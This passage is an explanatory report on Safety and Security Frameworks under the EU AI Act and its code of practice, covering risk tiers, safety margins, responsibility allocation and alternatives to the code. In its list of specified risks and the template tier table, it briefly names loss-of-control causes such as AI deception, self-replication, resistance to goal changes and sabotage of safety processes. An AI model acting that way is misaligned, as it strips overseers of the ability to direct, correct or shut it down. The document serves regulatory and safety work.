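# Safety and Security Frameworks of frontier AI developers and their alternatives under the EU AI Act

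## The EU duty and where safety frameworks came from

A Safety and Security Framework is a document in which the developer of a very capable AI model explains how it looks for severe risks, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model reaches that limit. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit themselves to adopting one. The law underneath the code contains no such requirement. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* puts four duties on the providers of the most capable models, a provider being a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must:

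- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level";
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

The word "framework" does not appear.

Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial tests and serious incidents, but it does not require a document for its broadest duty, to assess and mitigate risk. It also does not set a level of risk that is too high, or a point at which a provider must hold a model back. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers every general-purpose model, lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act therefore requires a written policy on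 copyright but not on risks such as biological weapons. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" about implementation and gave the duty to assess and mitigate as its example.

Under Article 56, codes of practice are to cover procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof" (text as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). On that basis, the Code created two documents, the Framework and the Model Report. In law, a Framework is therefore evidence that a provider uses to show it has met Article 55. A provider that can show this by "alternative adequate means" does not need one.

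### Which models the duty covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. The AI Office supervises the providers of these models. As a rule of thumb, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, it counts a model as general-purpose if the training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

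Only some of these models carry systemic risk in the Act's sense. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Nobody can measure all of this directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose figure, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

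Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

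The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were uneasy about the 10^25 threshold. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted it assuming only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They therefore designed the Framework's requirements for a handful of large developers. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Their suggestions included an updated threshold, tests based on capability rather than compute, and a faster way for providers to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but its text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

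Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Act does not cover models trained and used purely for internal research, and called this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risks. The Act's definitions support that reading for a model that never reaches the market. But Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's *development*, so a company that later releases the model cannot limit its assessment to what happens after launch.

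The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, although the name suggests a separate agency. A reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission.

### From company policies to the Code

Companies were writing such documents before the EU had finished its law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, patterned on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and committed the company to stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats and ruled out releasing a model that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place.

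In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary and had no regulator to enforce them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The common idea was to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and to tie safeguards to them, and the Code adopted it. Papadatos described the Framework as similar to the frontier safety policies that companies already had, and the chapter's wording also suggests this. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and bases that list partly on "international approaches".

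Independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, drafted the Code. The Commission released their first draft in November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). According to the consultancy BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups, on risk assessment, technical mitigation and internal risk management, together produced the safety chapter. Its chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the AI researcher Matthias Samwald. More than 1,400 stakeholders gave input, according to AI Frontiers.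 The Code came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and just over three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

It has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, concerns only the small number of providers under Article 55. The safety chapter consists of ten commitments, and most of them line up with the four duties:

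| Duty in Article 55(1) | Where the safety chapter develops it |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Commitment 3 (risk analysis) |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Commitments 2 to 5 (identifying, analysing and accepting risks; safety mitigations) |
| Report serious incidents | Commitment 9 |
| Secure the model | Commitment 6 (security mitigations) |

The remaining commitments have no direct counterpart in Article 55(1). Commitment 1 covers the Framework, Commitment 7 the Model Report, Commitment 8 the allocation of responsibility for risk inside the company, and Commitment 10 record-keeping and publication. In practice, these four give a regulator something to check the other six against.

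Signing is voluntary. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and adds xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A signatory does not necessarily have a Framework, because the safety chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, and the list also includes much smaller firms.

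Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following a harmonised standard would give a provider more, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. A provider that relies on the Code still has to demonstrate compliance, so CSET and AI Frontiers both overstated the Code's benefit when they described it as a presumption of conformity.

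### Voluntary policy, Framework and Model Report

The word "framework" is confusing, mostly because companies were using it before the Code defined it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary safety policy, a document about severe risks that a developer writes on its own initiative. The developer chooses which risks to cover and can revise the policy as it sees fit. Papadatos noted in July 2025, for instance, that Meta's policy left out loss of control. A voluntary policy has no special standing under the AI Act, but a company can adapt one to serve as its Framework.

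A Framework under the Code also applies to the whole company, but the European Commission's chapter prescribes what it must contain and who must see it. The Framework's stated purpose is to outline the processes and measures that keep systemic risks "acceptable". The company must approve the Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, which is a large concession, but it has to justify the choice to a regulator in writing.

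The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. A company with four such models on the market has one Framework and normally four Model Reports, though the Code permits a joint report where the assessment of one model cannot be understood without reference to another. In the report, the company must argue in detail that the model's risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The supporting evidence must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

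A company must normally submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Papadatos likened the Model Report to a model card, the account of a model and its testing that developers often publish at launch. The comparison is only partly apt, because developers write model cards for the public and choose what to include, whereas they send the Model Report to the AI Office and may redact it only where national security law requires.

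Suppose a new model is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than its developer expected. The Framework would give the level of cyber capability that calls for stronger safeguards and outline those safeguards. The test results and the case for releasing the model anyway belong in the Model Report. A voluntary policy may include any of this but doesn't have to.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

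| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, providers had binding duties that no regulator could enforce. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order a recall, and fine these providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)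 confirmed that enforcement started on schedule.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI *systems*, a category that includes tools for recruitment and biometric identification, to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, as are the four duties and the 10^25 presumption.

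One amendment does affect the Code. The AI Office and the Board used to assess jointly whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55. The Commission now makes that assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the change reduces only the Board's role.

The 2027 deadline applies only to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. These include the three that the chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced on the EU market: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Providers have had no extra time for newer models with systemic risk.

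## What a Safety and Security Framework must contain

A provider must state in its Framework what limits it sets on acceptable systemic risk, how it will notice a model approaching them, and what it will do then. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets out these contents in Measure 1.1, the first of the numbered requirements that make up the chapter's ten commitments.

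The measure requires a high-level description of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating risk, including any that it has planned but not yet introduced. The Framework must also contain:

- the "trigger points" at which the company runs quick extra tests on a model;
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- forecasts of when its models will pass the next level;
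- an account of whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and how;
- the allocation of responsibility for risk inside the company;
- the procedure for updating the document.

The company must justify its trigger points, criteria and forecasts, but it only has to describe the rest. All of it must take account of models on the market, models still in development and models that only the company itself uses.

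### How good the Framework has to be

A Framework must be "state-of-the-art". The chapter's glossary defines this phrase along with "best practice" and "appropriate", and the three terms set the standard for most of the other measures. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that ...". A method is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

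Best practice is a weak standard because a poor test would qualify if a handful of developers all adopted it. It is harder for developers to keep the state of the art low, since a university can advance it without their agreement.

The Framework as a whole must be state of the art, but its risk tiers and safety margin only have to be "appropriate". A company could argue that ordinary industry practice is good enough for those. This is harder to argue because signatories recognise, in a recital at the start of the chapter, that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that relies on a best practice must also keep a record of its reasons, in case the AI Office asks.

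In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the chapter, Campos (2025) expected the AI Office to update the meaning of "state-of-the-art" from time to time, so that the requirement keeps up with the field. (Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks.) The chapter sets no schedule for these updates. In a statement issued the day the European Commission published the Code, the chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Without such guidance, a provider and the regulator could easily disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art.

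### Which risks it must cover

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter describes the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess whatever it thinks of its own model:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.* The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or acquire a weapon, or by increasing the damage they could do.
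- *Loss of control.* Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes in the appendix include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI models on their own.
- *Cyber offence.* The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

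The company must also look for other systemic risks. It compiles a list of candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, risks to non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A candidate counts only if it meets every part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a company has considerable room to drop items from its list.

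For each remaining risk, the company must develop scenarios of how it could cause harm. Campos considered this one of the most important changes in the Code. Companies other than Meta had almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, and outsiders could hardly argue about whether a threshold was set at the right level without knowing what it was meant to prevent. But Measure 1.1 doesn't list the scenarios among the Framework's contents, so a company can put the details in its Model Reports instead.

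### Trigger points

A full risk assessment is slow, and a model can gain abilities between one assessment and the next. The Code therefore also requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points the company chooses and justifies. These evaluations can be automated benchmarks, and they do not have to meet the standards of rigour that apply to the main evaluations. The company can base its trigger points on factors such as time, training compute, stages of development, user access or the tools a model can use.

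METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of a hypothetical developer. The developer's trigger points for testing its model include each doubling of "effective compute", which usually means training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Without such improvements, a training run would pass three of these points between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The developer also tests the model after each phase of post-training, and before it gives more teams access to the model, gives the model new tools or uses it for significant internal work. METR cautioned that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and it left each company to fill in the reasons for its own trigger points.

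Depending on what the light tests show, the company may have to widen its assessment or run the full process in Measure 1.2, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must complete this process at least once before release, and repeat it afterwards whenever it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must normally also repeat the process every six months. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

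### Risk tiers and other acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1 sets the rules for deciding which risks are acceptable. For each risk, the company must define "systemic risk tiers", levels of risk that it can compare a model with.

The framework must define the tiers by what a model can do. It may also use other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of the risk. One advantage of including capabilities is that a company can test for them before anyone is harmed.

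The tiers must also be measurable. Campos noted in August 2025 that no company was systematically declaring in advance, for all its risks, what test score would make it stop, such as 70% on a particular test. He expected the Code to change this, and suspected that some companies had not set such figures even internally. But the glossary does not define "measurable", so a company might argue that an expert panel's verdict counts as a measurement.

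At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Otherwise the Framework would be of no use for the next, more capable model. A company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another above it.

A company might treat one tier as the signal for stronger safeguards and a higher one as a limit it will not pass, so reaching a tier does not automatically make a risk unacceptable. The Framework must describe how the company uses its tiers and justify why this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk matters because a model could stay just within the limit for each risk and still be too dangerous overall. METR pointed out that the Code prescribes no method for judging overall risk and listed some possibilities. One is to cap the probability of an outcome, for example at a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

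A company must define a measurable tier based on capability for each of the four specified risks, which are chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and manipulation. For other risks, it may use different criteria only if tiers are unsuitable. Harm to public mental health is a plausible case, since it may depend more on how many people use a model, and for what, than on how capable the model is.

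METR's template illustrates how specific tiers can be, and also where this is difficult:

| Risk | Illustrative tier in METR's template | Some of the safeguards required at that tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solves, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities; monitoring for misuse |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Guides non-experts well enough to significantly raise their chances with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Identity checks; filters on inputs and outputs; thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards |
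| Loss of control: AI research | Completes, half of the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Limits on unsupervised work; a safety argument that a governance board and an outside organisation approve |
| Loss of control: sabotage | Could sabotage safety-critical processes inside the developer | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning; minimal permissions; human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
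| Harmful manipulation | Blank | A published usage policy; monitoring of conversations |

METR invited companies to choose different tiers and warned that the safeguards might not be sufficient. METR presumes that a model has reached the biological tier if it performs about as well on biological benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already adopted precautions. METR noted that a company with a model at that level would therefore need a second, higher tier.

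The template leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its tier because METR reasoned that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people and that nuclear material is extremely hard to obtain. These may be good reasons, but the specified risk in the Code includes both kinds of weapon, so a company that copied the exclusion would have to defend it. The blank tier for manipulation is a bigger problem because the Code requires a measurable threshold for that risk, and METR proposed none, although it made concrete proposals for the other three risks.

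### Safeguards for each tier

For each tier, the Framework must describe the safety and security measures that the company would need once a model reaches that tier. Safety measures limit what users can do with the model, while security measures protect the model, above all against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In METR's template, most security measures have to be in place before the company develops a model at the tier, because someone could steal it before its release, but identity checks on customers can wait until the company offers the model to outsiders.

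The Code requires only a "high-level" description of these measures. "We would strengthen our filters" satisfies that requirement, but an outsider could not use it to check whether the company had done what it planned. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, goes further and recommends that companies map each capability threshold for biological risk to a named response. It also found that regulators have little visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying results.

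### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

A test score is only an estimate of what a model can do, so Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin appropriate to the risk. The company must consider that the model may improve after the assessment, that testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities, and that users may bypass or disable the safeguards. It can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

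Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision before it continues. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

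This example and its figures are invented. A company's Framework includes a test of how well a model can solve problems in virology experiments. The company sets a tier at a score of 70% and requires three safeguards at that level: filters that block dangerous answers, identity checks for researchers who need fuller access, and stronger protection of the weights. Its safety margin is 10 percentage points, with five for abilities that the testers may have missed and five for improvements after the test, such as better search tools. The new model scores 62%.

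With the margin, the company has to treat the score as 72%, so the model counts as having reached the tier. The filters and the protection of the weights are ready, but the identity checks are not, so the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria and it cannot release the model as planned. Without the margin, the model would be eight points below the tier and the company could release it with its ordinary safeguards.

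The company finishes the identity checks and assesses the model again. The score is still 62%, and the company still treats it as 72%, but all three safeguards are now in place and testers have failed to get past the filters. The company determines that the risk is acceptable and releases the model. Its Model Report has to justify the decision in detail, including the margin.

The ten-point margin covers only error in estimating the model's capability. The company needs to allow separately for the possibility that the filters fail, for example by testing them against stronger attacks than it expects. It is also unclear whether the 70% tier still counts as the one that the model has not reached, because the model's raw score is below 70% but the score plus the margin is not. A careful company would avoid the question by adding a higher tier, for example at 85%.

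If the model had scored 58%, the company would have treated the score as 68% and could have gone ahead, because the tier starts at 70%. But if it had already planned an upgrade that would probably have taken the model past 70%, the rule on foreseeable risks would have required it to prepare the safeguards first.

Measure 4.2 does not distinguish temporary safeguards from permanent ones, so a company can still use temporary ones if it can justify the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Campos read the rule on not proceeding more strictly, and thought it went further than some company policies of the time. He cited Anthropic's, which he understood to allow short-term safeguards if a model reached a threshold before the long-term ones were ready, and he thought the Code would rule this out.

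### Forecasts and outside influence

For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has spaces for an early, a middle and a late date (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles).

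The forecasts matter because some safeguards take a long time to build. If a company expects to reach a tier in nine months but needs a year to secure the model's weights to the level it set for that tier, it has to speed up the security work or delay the model. A regulator who reads the forecast can see the problem before the model exists.

The company must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and if so, by what process. Influence through the results of independent evaluations does not count here. Because the company only has to describe this, it can state that outsiders have no influence and still comply.

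### Who is responsible

Measure 8.1 divides the work of managing risk into four responsibilities, and the Framework must describe how the company has allocated them. The chapter includes a model arrangement. A company that follows it, as appropriate for its risks, benefits from a presumption that it has met the measure:

| Responsibility | The task | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
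| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk management, including through risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
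| Assurance | Assuring the board that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help as appropriate |

In the model arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or products. This separation is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it gives the company a top executive whose job does not depend on the next release. A company can organise itself differently as long as it defines responsibilities clearly at all levels and the result suits its structure. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, in which a single board member takes on the oversight.

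The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power (Measure 8.2) and promote a "healthy risk culture" (Measure 8.3). According to the chapter, signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities.

Many of these terms leave room for argument, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a guide to reading them. The EU's Publications Office released it on 28 October 2026. It covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It follows the usual method for EU law, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related laws, then the purpose. It also applies the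 principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. On that approach, a company would be unlikely to satisfy the measure by appointing a chief risk officer who has no access to test results.

The report compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations on what providers should do first and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Companies can depart from these recommendations, but they come from the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office's safety unit, so a company that ignores the checklist should be prepared to explain why.

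### Deadlines, reviews and changes

The company must "confirm" its Framework, which means obtaining whatever approvals its own governance rules require, by four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a new model or two weeks before it releases the model, whichever is earlier. For example, if a company notifies the Commission on 11 January 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 March, the two dates are 8 and 15 February, so the Framework is due on 8 February. If the company brings the release forward to 15 February, the deadline moves to 1 February.

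Under these dates, a company writing its first Framework could test the model in January and set its tiers after seeing the scores. The Code does not forbid this, although it would defeat the point of setting limits in advance. Doing this is harder with later models, because the company then has to change a Framework that the AI Office already holds.

Measure 1.3 requires the company to review the Framework at least every 12 months from the release, so by 1 March 2028 in this example. For *adequacy*, the company assesses whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For *adherence*, it records every instance in which it did not follow the Framework, with the reasons. If it is at risk of failing to follow the Framework in future, it must also draw up a plan to put this right.

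The company must review the Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has been or will be materially undermined. The chapter's examples are a major change in how the company develops its models, a serious incident or near miss, and a change in the risks, such as safeguards becoming less effective. The incident can involve a similar model from another developer, so one company's accident may oblige its competitors to review their Frameworks.

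Each new version needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes what has changed and why. A change to Anthropic's voluntary policy shows why this is useful. According to Campos, Anthropic changed its definition of a security level ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the level no longer covered insider threats. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk, but Campos thought it had probably also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. Under the Code, the AI Office would learn of such a change and the stated reason, but it would still have to work out whether that was the real reason.

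### The objection that companies set their own limits

In the virology example, the outcome depended on where the company set the tier and how large a margin it chose. The Code fixes neither number. With the tier at 80%, or with a margin of five points, the company could have released the same model immediately with its ordinary safeguards.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, November 2026) makes this objection. The Code requires providers to justify their acceptance criteria, but they keep discretion over how much justification to give and what counts as adequate. They also have discretion over how they measure capabilities. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model had the ability and was merely declining to help. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but it is a choice about which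 error is worse, and nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as one. Such choices can be decisive. If the model in the virology example had refused a tenth of the questions, counting the refusals as successes instead of failures would have raised its score from 62% to 72%.

Companies' own documents partly support the objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how well each provider defined the level of risk it would tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, and the best, Meta, reached 22%. No provider documented a process for setting this level, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. Most described it in words, but often vaguely. For instance, Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

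The Code guards against arbitrary limits by requiring companies to justify the limits they set, which rules out some approaches. Google DeepMind, for example, had stated that it attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) because those thresholds were exploratory. That would not be enough in a Framework, because Appendix 1.4 lists misalignment as a cause of loss of control, and loss of control must have measurable tiers. A company must also argue that its tiers *ensure* acceptable risk, which is a demanding standard, and show that argument to a regulator who can also read its competitors' arguments.

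Campos saw this freedom as a strength. The Code mostly sets goals and lets companies find the best way to reach them, and every detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable. He thought this makes it harder to satisfy the letter of a measure while missing its purpose. The recitals support his view because they require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under that reading, a tier set too high for any model to reach would fail, even if it were measurable and based on capability.

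The duty to justify works less well against a limit that is only somewhat too lenient. To challenge a tier of 80%, the AI Office would have to show that it was not "appropriate", which requires a way to convert a score into an amount of harm. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but these estimates may not provide that conversion, because the Code accepts purely verbal ones and lists "moderate" as an example. Campos had hoped for ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people. A company can instead defend its tier by calling the risk below it moderate, which leaves the AI Office little to check.

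A threshold fixed by the regulator would not solve this today. METR noted in its template that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm, so an official limit of 70% would be as hard to defend as a company's own. Martino Lena also considers it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. For now, it is reasonable to let companies propose limits and require them to give reasons. This requires a regulator with enough expertise to reject bad reasons. The chairs of the safety chapter recognised this in July 2025 and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

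Current proposals for improvement mainly aim to make companies' choices easier to compare. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps at which value judgements enter a model's development and testing, and that every provider state its decision and reasons at each step. GovAI found that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological evaluations hard to compare across providers. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. Martino Lena proposes the list for the next revision of the Code, while some of GovAI's recommendations would need either a revised Code or new guidance from the AI Office.

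## What the AI Act accepts in place of the Code

No developer has to adopt a Framework, because the law lets a company prove compliance in other ways. Under the EU AI Act's Article 55(2), the provider of a model with systemic risk has three ways to show that it meets its four duties:

- *A code of practice.* The provider may rely on one until a harmonised standard comes out.
- *A harmonised standard.* A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties.
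- *Alternative adequate means.* A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate these "for assessment by the Commission".

A provider does not have to justify choosing alternative means. Recital 117 of the Act (European Union, 2024) allows them where no code or standard exists and where providers "choose not to rely on those". But Article 55(2) does not define "adequate", prescribe a form for demonstrating adequacy, or set the Commission a deadline for its assessment, so a company could release a model without knowing whether the Commission will accept its approach.

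Until July 2026, the Commission could extend the Code beyond its signatories by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply an EU law. Approval would have given the Code "general validity within the Union", and CSET (2025) expected the Commission to grant it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, removed this power. According to Recital 41, such approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on the Code because the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The Act never defined "general validity", but the change removes any uncertainty about what it might have meant for companies outside the Code.

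### No standard exists for these models yet

The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) already extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that meet a harmonised standard. Such a standard would be valuable because, as the European Commission explains, the presumption shifts the burden of proof. The authorities would have to show that the company broke the rules, whereas a signatory of the Code has to show that it followed them.

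No such standard exists so far. The Commission has listed requests to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but all ten fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, for the news service MLex, that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models because it wanted to test the Code first. As a result, companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The amendment of July 2026 requires the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product law at the same time.

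The history of the high-risk standards suggests that 2030 is a realistic date. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI in June 2021 and expected to publish the first of these standards in 2026. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The legislators cited the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

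In guidelines issued eight days after the Code, the European Commission (2025) described a code of practice as a temporary tool for use until standards are ready. If standards arrive in 2030, the Code will have been in use for about five years. The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies are late or their work is unsatisfactory, but only after it has requested a standard.

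For now, a company that does not follow the Code must show compliance by alternative means, even if it is certified under an existing international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. That standard gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission has found that its goals do not match the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems. According to the guidelines, the AI Office "may take into account" relevant technical standards when it assesses compliance, so a certificate could support a company's case but would not be enough on its own.

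### Three meanings of "alternative"

People use "alternative" for three different things in this area, and only one of them takes a company outside the Code.

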